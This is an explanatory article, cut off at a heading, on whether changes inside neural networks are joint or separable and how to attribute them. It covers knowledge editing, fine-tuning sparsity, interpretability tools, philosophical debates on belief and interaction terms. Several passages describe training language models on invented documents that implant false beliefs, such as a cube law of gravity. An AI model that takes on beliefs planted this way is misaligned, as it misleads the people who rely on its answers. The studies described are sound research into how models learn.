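# Joint or separable change in the internal representations of neural networks, and how to attribute it to causes

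## What it means for a network to change as a whole or in parts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs on a chosen measure, and in the process the network develops internal patterns that represent words, quantities, facts and rules. Further training changes these patterns. Researchers who compare a network before and after such a change ask whether the network changed as a whole or through several smaller updates that could each have happened alone, and what caused the change.

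In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, a network that writes text by predicting what comes next, on invented documents that treat a false law of gravity as established science. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance; in the false law, it falls with the cube. To be consistent, the model has to change its formula, its verbal statement of the law and its worked numbers. Doubling the distance now has to leave an eighth of the force instead of a quarter, and a planet on a circular orbit at four times the Earth's distance from the Sun has to take 16 Earth years to complete an orbit instead of 8. The cube law alone does not determine whether the Earth's own year gets longer. The trained model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the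 law, it identified the law as false.

An edit can also change one form of a rule in a network without changing the others. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and altered each in three forms: a formula, a description and a worked example. For the geometric mean of two numbers, the formula √(a×b) becomes √(a+b), the description becomes the square root of the sum, and the answer for 16 and 9 changes from 12 to 5. They then edited GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using MEMIT, an established method for writing new facts directly into the weights. The edited model gave the requested answers about 89% of the time, but scored only about 11% on a test of whether the new rule held across all three forms. MEMIT edited each form separately, so a change to the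 formula mostly did not carry over to the description and the worked example.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers the network computes while processing a text are its activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains or edits the network.

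Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, here with the inputs to each component left out:

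h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector that encodes the token itself. The formula could suggest that a transformer consists of parts whose effects simply add up. For one run of one fixed network they nearly do, apart from a rescaling step between layers. But each term depends on what the earlier layers have written, so a change to layer 3 also alters what layer 4 computes. Adding up contributions within a run is therefore no guarantee that the effects of *changes* will add up. A circuit, in this vocabulary, is a set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation.

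A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. It is distributed when many units encode each item and each unit helps encode many items, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work. This is one reason to expect joint change, since changing a unit that helps encode fifty concepts may disturb all fifty. But joint change isn't guaranteed, because concepts often seem to correspond to directions in activation space, and a change along one direction can leave another unaffected if the two do not overlap.

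Each training step runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs were. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that weight if all the others stayed fixed. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to update all the weights at once. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies, while in reinforcement learning it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

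### Three claims behind the word "joint"

Someone who reports that several things in a network changed jointly may mean that they changed at the same time, that their effects depend on each other, or that they have one cause. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on a mixture of Finnish recipes and chess games, and the model improves at both Finnish and chess between two checkpoints. If the recipes alone would have produced the gain in Finnish and the games alone the gain in chess, then the two changes merely coincided.

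A network with only two weights can show dependence between changes. Suppose it multiplies its input by the first weight and the result by the second. If the weights are 2 and 3, an input of 1 gives 6. Raising only the first weight to 3 gives 9, a gain of 3, and raising only the second to 4 gives 8, a gain of 2. Raising both gives 12, a gain of 6, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate gains. This extra 1, called the interaction term, can't be attributed to either change alone. It would be the same if one team had raised the first weight in March on its own data and another team had raised the second in June on different data, so changes can be dependent even if they happen at different times and have different causes.

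Two changes in a network can have the same cause even if they happen at different times and can be undone separately. For example, a network trained on a textbook chapter about an invented country might learn the country's capital early and its currency thousands of steps later. Erasing one fact might leave the other intact, even though the network learned both from the same chapter.

The term joint revision belongs to the second claim and means a change whose effect is not the sum of the effects of its parts taken one at a time. Separable updates are changes to different parts whose effects do add up, within a stated tolerance, for a stated division into parts and a stated measure. Whether updates are separable can depend on the measure and the division. If the toy network is measured by the logarithm of its output, the interaction disappears, because the two changes multiply the output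 by 3/2 and by 4/3, and the logarithms of these factors add exactly. If both weights count as one part, there are no separate parts to interact. In the gravity case, a model may well learn the formula and the worked numbers in the same afternoon from the same documents, and the two updates could still be separable.

### Weights, representations and behaviour

A change can look joint at one level of description and separable, or even absent, at another. Replace the toy network's weights of 2 and 3 with 6 and 1. Both weights have moved and the signal between them has tripled, but the output is what it was. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear step between them. If W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices, one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix Q and the second by its inverse,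 and the product stays the same:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

A network's internal representations can vary widely without affecting how well it performs a task. For a task that sorts items into a hierarchy, some weights give a perfect solution even though the internal representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, changing W₂ alone alters the output but not the internal representations.

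So comparing representations cannot replace comparing behaviour without further assumptions. Braun and colleagues find one condition that links the two. If a network's output must be robust to random noise in its weights, the network must adopt representations that reflect its task. Robustness to input noise does not require this. They proved these results only for linear networks, though simulations of non-linear networks showed the same pattern.

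In language models, a change can be widespread at one level and limited at another. Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights even when its purpose is limited. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints and found that such fine-tuning had changed roughly 85 to 94% of the weights. Narrow training can also change activations widely while ordinary conversation with the model reveals little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used model diffing, which compares the internal features of two related models. The study ran narrowly fine-tuned models on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations and the original model's over the first five tokens. When this difference was added to the activations of a model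 that had acquired a preference for cats, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cats. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, so the effect may be due more to this style of training than to fine-tuning in general.

In the opposite case, a few weights have a large effect on behaviour. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion of them. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose more than 3,600-fold. Perplexity rose on a similar scale in a larger model from the same family, and three models from other families also collapsed. Five further models showed no measurable effect, but the researchers had picked those weights by size alone and may have missed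 the ones that matter.

Such weights, on which the rest of the network relies, may be poor ones to train alone. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights they had ranked as most important and froze the rest, OLMo-1B's accuracy on a science quiz fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised it to 64%.

A change with few degrees of freedom can still alter many weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train thirteen numbers, which raised the score of a model with seven billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Each number scales a fixed random pattern, and the method adds the combined patterns to weight matrices throughout the network, so a very large number of weights change together.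 The gain may be smaller than it appears, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88% on the same problems. Across six mathematics tests, training the thirteen numbers raised the average score from 40 to 50, compared with 55 for training every weight. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) restricted the update of a model with 32 billion weights to rank one, meaning that the change to a matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. This still recovered 73 to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning.

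### What a change may be traced to

Researchers may attribute a change to components inside the network, to the training data, or to the objective or optimiser, and all three explanations can be right. A full account of the gravity case might name the layers that represent the new law, the documents the network learned it from, and the loss and step size that led to the final weights.

Researchers often use four tools to find components. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity. Ablation removes or neutralises a component's output and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the input, restores one internal state at a time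 and measures how far each restoration recovers the original answer.

Wang and colleagues used causal tracing on their mathematical and physical rules. They added noise to the words that name the rule, such as "geometric mean", and then restored the MLP states layer by layer. In GPT-J, restoring layers 2 to 4 best recovered formulas and verbal descriptions, while restoring layers 13 to 15 best recovered worked numbers. This suggests that the forms of a rule rely on different depths of the network, which is consistent with their failure to change together. However, these results come from a single checkpoint, and Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, point out that explaining one checkpoint is not enough to determine whether a feature was there before the training in question or arose from it. They call for comparing two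 checkpoints, setting a threshold beyond which a difference in behaviour counts as a shift, and using placebo controls to separate the effect of a particular intervention from the general drift that any training produces.

Controls matter just as much when the suspected cause is the data. In experiments reported in the LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with three billion weights shifted its related beliefs in the direction the new fact implied, but its control beliefs, which should not have changed, shifted too. This makes the shift in related beliefs weaker evidence that the new fact caused it. In a model with eight billion weights, the control beliefs were steadier, but the related beliefs shifted less reliably.

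The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. Training just thirteen parameters, Morris and colleagues reached 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training. But the supervised runs trained on answers from an outside source, while the reinforcement learning runs trained on the model's own answers, so the runs differed in data as well as objective.

The cause assigned to a change can depend on how the change is counted, as a dispute about reinforcement learning shows. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alters only about 5 to 30% of a model's weights, scattered over nearly all the matrices. They attributed this to the training data, which lie close to what the model would have written anyway. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) instead attributes the sparsity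 to rounding. The gradients reach nearly every weight, but the bfloat16 format keeps so few digits that a weight changes only if the step exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's own size. At a typical learning rate of three millionths, rounding erases most steps. Training in full precision makes the sparsity disappear. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) had already accepted that rounding amplifies the visible sparsity, but denied that it causes the underlying bias in where the updates fall. The updates overlap less than chance would predict with the weights that dominate each matrix.

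The full-precision result shows that the share of weights that "changed" depends on the number format, so it does not measure the size of any separate module that reinforcement learning switches on. Explaining why the updates are so small, and why they affect the weights they do, still requires studying the data and the optimiser.

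## Philosophical arguments over whether a network's beliefs can change one at a time

Philosophers argued over whether beliefs can change one at a time well before anyone could inspect a large trained network. Part of the argument is about what someone must give up when a prediction fails. Another part is about whether a system could store its beliefs in a form that lets one of them change alone. A network's "beliefs" need only be information about the world that it stores and uses to produce its outputs.

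### Evidence bears on many beliefs at once

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. To predict an orbit from Newton's law of gravity, an astronomer also needs the laws of motion, a list of the bodies that pull on one another, and assumptions about the telescope. Write H for the law, A for the auxiliary assumptions, C for the conditions of observation and O for the predicted observation:

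(H and A and C) → O

not O

therefore: not H, or not A, or not C

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which of the assumptions behind it to give up. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this argument from physics to knowledge in general. He described beliefs as a web, with reports of observation at the edge and logic and mathematics near the centre. People could in principle give up any belief, but they prefer to keep the central ones because so many others depend on them.

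Philosophers call this view holism, but Duhem's argument for it does not show that beliefs must change together. The astronomers repaired their prediction by changing a single assumption. Their evidence left open which assumption to change, which is compatible with each one being changeable alone. The case for joint revision also needs Quine's point that giving up a belief may force changes in the beliefs that rested on it. How far those changes spread depends on the belief. Adding a planet slightly alters a few predicted orbits, while changing the exponent in the law of gravity alters nearly all of them.

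Michael Friedman, in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), objected that Quine's web of belief treats principles with different roles as if they were alike. Friedman divided Newton's physics into three layers. Mathematics, including calculus, supplies the language of the theory. Coordinating principles, here the laws of motion, connect the mathematics to measurable things, for instance by fixing what counts as an acceleration. Experiments then test the empirical laws, such as the law of gravity. The second law of motion couldn't be written down without calculus, and the law of gravity wouldn't be testable without the laws of motion. Friedman agreed with Quine that no layer is permanent, since Einstein changed all of them. But a new coordinating principle changes what counts as a test, so scientists can't adopt it in the way they correct an empirical law.

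The false law of gravity that Slocum and colleagues taught to a language model changes only the empirical layer. A model that adopts the cube law can keep the calculus and the second law of motion, and it needs both to work out the 16-year orbit. Without the second law, it couldn't work out an orbit under either law of gravity. Predictions from the law of gravity therefore depend on the second law, but the second law doesn't depend on the law of gravity. An interaction term can't be used to detect this one-way dependence, because its value is the same whichever change is counted first. Testing for Friedman's layers in a network would require separate measurements of how changing the laws of motion affects answers about gravity and how changing the law of gravity affects answers about motion. A follower of Quine might reply that calling a belief "central" only ever meant that other beliefs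 depend on it in this one-way fashion, which would leave only a dispute about whether the layers have sharp boundaries.

In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested a prediction they drew from Quine's picture, that language models favour general facts over incidental ones. They collected one-sentence facts from a school-science dataset, used GPT-3.5 to invent observations that contradict them, and filtered the results by hand, which left 1,709 cases. For example, a report of a shark in a freshwater lake could be used to contradict the fact that sharks live in oceans. In an explanation task, the model chose between denying the fact outright and citing a special circumstance. In a revision task, it chose whether to change the fact or a statement that nothing unusual was going on. In a writing task, it wrote its own conclusion. The score is the share of answers that kept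 the general fact.

| Model | Explanation | Revision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 64.3% | 42.8% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |

GPT-4 kept the fact in about four explanations out of five, but in fewer than one revision out of six, although the choice was much the same in both tasks. Kim and Thorne interpret this as partial, context-dependent holism. The wording of the revision task may explain some of the difference. To keep the fact, a model had to choose a negative statement to revise, such as "there are *no* extraordinary asteroids passing by", and it may be easier to choose the statement that the observation directly contradicts. People also found revision harder. All five volunteers kept the fact more than half the time when explaining, but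 only three of another five did so when revising.

These nine models all date from 2023 or earlier. The results also can't show whether Quine or Friedman is right, because "Sharks live in oceans" is an ordinary empirical generalisation, neither near the centre of Quine's web nor one of Friedman's coordinating principles.

Only one of Kim and Thorne's experiments changed any weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on sentences that directly denied general facts. The model came to mark those facts as false about as readily as it did ordinary factual statements, so the general facts had no special protection against direct denial. Training on contrary observations, however, left the general facts in place. The experiment tested only the denied statements, so it could not show whether related statements also changed, as they would in a joint revision.

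### Two small networks and an argument against beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) considered how beliefs are stored and challenged everyday psychology, which explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires. They argued that it assumes *propositional modularity*, the claim that beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

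Discreteness means that someone can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay as they were. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The causal part concerns which belief leads someone to a conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one he used.

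Older computer models of memory easily fit the assumption that beliefs can change one at a time. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so a programmer can delete one proposition and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that in their view doesn't fit this assumption. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units (those between input and output) and 1 output unit. A sentence enters as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. They trained the network on ten true sentences (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false ones (such as "Fish have legs") until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B, which had the same design, in the same way but added one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs".

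In Network A, many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight helps to encode many sentences. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" alone. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. They added that the differences between A and B are many and widespread, and don't correspond to the extra sentence in any systematic way. They also argued that "believes that dogs have fur" would not pick out a natural kind, because the indefinitely many networks that could store this information have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe.

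Their overall thesis is that if networks of this sort are the right psychological model of human memory, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. They took no position on whether the networks are the right model.

### How much the comparison can support

Ramsey and colleagues trained networks A and B separately and reported neither the starting weights nor any repeat runs. Training of this kind normally begins from random weights, so the differences between A and B include both the effect of adding "Fish have eggs" and any variation that would have occurred between two runs on the same sixteen sentences.

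That variation between runs could be large. Reordering the four hidden units gives 24 arrangements with identical outputs. If the units use the standard S-shaped function σ, for which σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), one can also reverse the sign of a hidden unit's total input and preserve the outputs by adjusting its outgoing weights and the output biases. With four units, this multiplies the number of arrangements by 16, giving 384 sets of weights that produce the same outputs as Network A. A second run could end near any of them. A fair comparison would train many copies of both networks from matched starting weights, or start Network B from Network A's final weights.

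After training, Network A can acquire the seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", through a change to four weights that leaves its outputs for the original sixteen unchanged. In the input codes that Ramsey and colleagues published, "Fish have eggs" switches on two input units, the ninth and the tenth, that are off for all sixteen original sentences. The weights leading out of those two units therefore have no effect on the original outputs. The four weights from the ninth unit to the hidden units can be adjusted until "Fish have eggs" delivers the same total input to each hidden unit as "Fish have fins" does. The output must then be the same as for "Fish have fins", which is above 0.9.

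This is possible, but training probably didn't change Network B that way, since training also adjusts weights that several sentences share. The method would have side effects on untrained sentences such as "Dogs have eggs", and it wouldn't work for "Cats have legs", whose code has no input unit of its own. Still, it shows that scattered differences between two trained networks don't rule out a local way of making the same change. In their answers, as opposed to their weights, A and B can disagree on at most one of the seventeen sentences, because both met the training standard on the other sixteen.

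### Objections and replies

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated the objection that a network might store propositions discretely in an unnoticed way. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase only that sentence. They conceded that they had no argument against such a hidden code and that its discovery would seriously undermine their case, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. The four-weight change meets only part of that burden, because it shows how a proposition could be added to the network but not how Network B stores it.

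Other critics proposed identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of hidden activity that the sentence produces, which in Network A is 21, 75, 73, 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, while a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. They also rejected the suggestion that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because dispositions endure but aren't separately active. They could make no sense of the idea that the disposition for the belief about the closed hotel was active on one occasion while the disposition for the belief about the cancelled train was inactive.

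They answered the complaint that their networks were toys, unable to generalise or to learn a fact from being told it once, by saying that the conditional thesis didn't require them to defend the networks. They also pointed out that Network A does generalise. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set. This may be better evidence for joint change than the comparison of A with B, because the network can't have learned that cats have legs through a separate update for that belief if no training example stated it.

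It also suggests how to make sense of the question they called senseless. One could retrain Network A from the same starting weights, leaving out "Dogs have legs", and see whether it still gives a high output for "Cats have legs". The result might well be messy, with several training sentences each contributing a little, but it would still answer the question. Clouseau's case has no real counterpart in Network A anyway, because the network takes in one sentence and returns one number, and never derives one belief from another.

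Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in Ramsey and colleagues' argument, which moves from "no discrete part represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role". That step works only if a representation has to occupy a discrete part to have effects, and they gave no argument for this. Egan noted that geneticists say a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the chemical structure that realises the gene may have no distinct role in biochemical theory.

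Egan also doubted that people ever lose exactly one belief. Someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also loses the beliefs that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. If a test on a network counts a belief and its immediate consequences as separate parts, it will therefore show a joint revision wherever beliefs are logically connected.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, argued against the idea that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple distributed network in which one representation can appear or disappear without the others.

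A network can change one answer without changing another, even when the same weights help to store both. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. With weights 4 and 2, the input (1, 1) gives 6 and the input (1, −1) gives 2. Raising both weights by 1 changes the first answer to 8 and leaves the second at 2. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 instead leaves the first answer at 6 and changes the second to 4. Making both updates gives 8 and 4, so their effects add up exactly.

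The two answers change independently because the chosen inputs are at right angles to each other. If the second input were (1, 0), the update that raises the first answer from 6 to 8 would also raise the second from 4 to 5. An update aimed at one belief can therefore change another. This isn't an interaction, because the combined effect of several updates to this network would still be the sum of their separate effects.

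A defender of Ramsey and colleagues can still ask whether the features that are active one at a time in Forster and Saidel's network are also the ones that are truly distributed. In the arithmetic example, the weights are distributed and the answers are discrete, so whether it counts as propositional modularity depends on whether one identifies beliefs with the weights or with the answers.

### Neurons with one main job

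Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks in which information is widely distributed and hidden units have no clear meaning individually. Until recently, most interpretability researchers would have said that language models fit both conditions. A neuron (a hidden unit of an MLP layer) often responds to unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

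*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata counts 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. For language models, the essay estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are considered separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called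 it little more than a hunch, *MIT Technology Review* reported.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, describes neurons as sparse: few of them matter at a time. Its test model sends each token through a few specialised blocks with 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 most active neurons raised the model's loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. By that count, more neurons take part in each prediction as models grow, so an explanation of any one prediction has to cover more of them.

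In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

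One of their examples shows the difference between a neuron with one job and a belief that can change alone. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single, readable job, but the model uses it for two unrelated facts. Altering its output vector could affect both facts, or neither if enough other neurons also contribute "John". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning also reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, so new behaviour may share parts with old behaviour.

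Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, looked for basic units among directions in activation space. They write each activation vector as a sum of at most K directions from a large dictionary, and ask when the sum can be broken up in only one way. They prove that this holds if the greatest overlap μ between any two directions satisfies

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

With three directions active at once, the overlap has to stay below 0.2, and with fifty, below about 0.01. They call directions that pass this test representational atoms, and found sets that came close to passing it in several language and image models. They then compared the atoms with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, a dictionary that experts annotated by hand. A single atom matched a whole unit of meaning in only about 1% of cases, and most units needed more than six atoms.

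Hu and colleagues also found that neurons do badly on their test of distinctness. This finding and the seemingly contrary ones from Goodfire and Anthropic could both be right, because Hu and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the representation itself, whereas the other two groups studied the hidden units of MLP layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that because a human concept usually corresponds to several atoms, an edit along one direction may change only part of the concept or disturb other concepts that overlap with it. They offer this as a possible explanation for failed edits, but did not test it with edits of their own.

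If the neuron findings hold up, language models don't meet the condition that hidden units lack a clear meaning, so the 1990 argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. The condition that information is widely distributed has more support, since the facts in Shone and Dunlap's study and the concepts in Hu and colleagues' study are both spread over many units. None of these studies changed one belief and checked whether the others stayed the same.

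### From concepts to beliefs

A list of active concepts doesn't determine what a network believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it, has it as a goal or only supposes it. As a long-term aim, Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a tool that would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other such attitudes over time. For a system that may not have a mind, Chalmers accepts "generalised" attitudes. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, because it represents the temperature and has a target.

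Chalmers locates lasting beliefs in a network's weights and momentary judgements in its activations. This accounts for the kangaroo example, because a belief can stay in the weights while nothing activates it. Unlike Ramsey and colleagues, Chalmers holds that a system can have beliefs even if its architecture isn't built around them. Among current tools, sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find directions like Hu and colleagues' atoms, are better at finding concepts than propositions. Probes can sometimes recover a proposition. In work that Chalmers cites, researchers combined probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country to read off statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but they had to decide in advance what kinds of statement to look for.

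No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active judgements or to the most significant attitudes. A more ambitious version, *reason logging*, would also record which earlier attitudes led to each new one. For Clouseau, it would have to record whether his belief about the closed hotel or his belief about the cancelled train led him to suspect the butler. Ramsey and colleagues thought this kind of question had no clear meaning for a network like theirs.

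## Measuring interaction and dividing a change among its causes

Asking which belief led Clouseau to suspect the butler may or may not make sense. A similar question about the parts of a network has a measurable answer, provided an experimenter can change each part separately. For two changes, A and B, the experimenter runs the network four times: with neither change, with A alone, with B alone and with both. Write f for the quantity of interest, such as a test score or the loss. The interaction term, the total change minus the two separate effects, is then

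I(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

If a network computes f = ab and training moves its weights (a, b) from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the output rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Moving only a gives an output of 2, an effect of 1. Moving only b gives an output of 3, an effect of 2. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so two fifths of the change appears only when both weights move.

Experimenters often start from the trained network and undo one change at a time. Undoing the change to a lowers the output from 6 to 3, and undoing the change to b lowers it from 6 to 2. These losses of 3 and 4 sum to 7, which exceeds the total change of 5 by 2, the size of the interaction. The separate effects of making each change alone summed to 3, which falls short of the total by the same amount. An ablation study could therefore attribute 60% of a gain to one part and 80% to another without error.

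The interaction can also be negative. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example f = a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. Each weight backs up the other, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

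### Why many parts need so many tests

Suppose the network has a third weight, c, which moves from 1 to 2, so that f = abc rises from 1 to 12. Changing a, b or c alone raises f by 1, 2 or 1 respectively. The pairs add interactions of 2 (a with b), 1 (a with c) and 2 (b with c). These effects and interactions sum to 9, but the total change is 11. The remaining 2 appears only when all three weights change.

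For any set S of changes, the part of the effect that needs all of S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of changes in S. Adding up I(S) over all the non-empty sets gives the total change. With n parts there are 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one, and a full account has to test each of them, because a network could behave predictably under every other combination and surprise the experimenter on the last. A lock with ten dials opens only when all ten are right, and no test of nine dials would reveal that.

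Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the same count for the components of a language model. Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, has 144 attention heads and MLPs, so testing every combination of them would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Testing only the 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it assumes that interactions among three or more components are small.

### One change, several verdicts

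As with the earlier toy network, the interaction between a and b vanishes on a logarithmic scale. If the output is instead scored as pass or fail, the interaction depends on the pass mark. If the network passes when its output is at least 5, it passes only with both changes, so the whole effect is interaction. If the pass mark is 1.5, either change alone is enough, and the interaction is −1.

Test accuracy depends on whether the model's answers cross a threshold, while the log-probability of the right answer varies smoothly. Two teams using these different measures on the same fine-tuned model could therefore disagree about whether its changes were separable, and both be right. The differences between measures can also be subtle. Ji and colleagues, who studied how Pythia-1B completes sequences of brackets, point out that raising the scores of all closing brackets equally leaves the differences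 between those scores unchanged, but makes each bracket more probable relative to ordinary words.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a part. Describe the two weights by their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. Then

ab = (s² − d²)/4

and the effects of s and d simply add. Training moves s from 2 to 5 and d from 0 to −1. Moving s alone makes both weights 2.5 and the output 6.25. Moving d alone makes the weights 0.5 and 1.5 and the output 0.75. The effects are 5.25 and −0.25, which sum to exactly 5.

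| Measure | Parts | First part alone | Second part alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a and b | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Logarithm of output | a and b | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 5 | a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass mark of 1.5 | a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output | s and d | 5.25 | −0.25 | 5 | 0 |

The starting network and the trained network are the same in every row. The network stores a and b separately, which is a good reason to prefer them as the parts when the question is about components. But when Morris and colleagues trained only thirteen numbers, each number changed weights throughout the network at once, so a part in their experiment was more like s than like a.

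### The Shapley value

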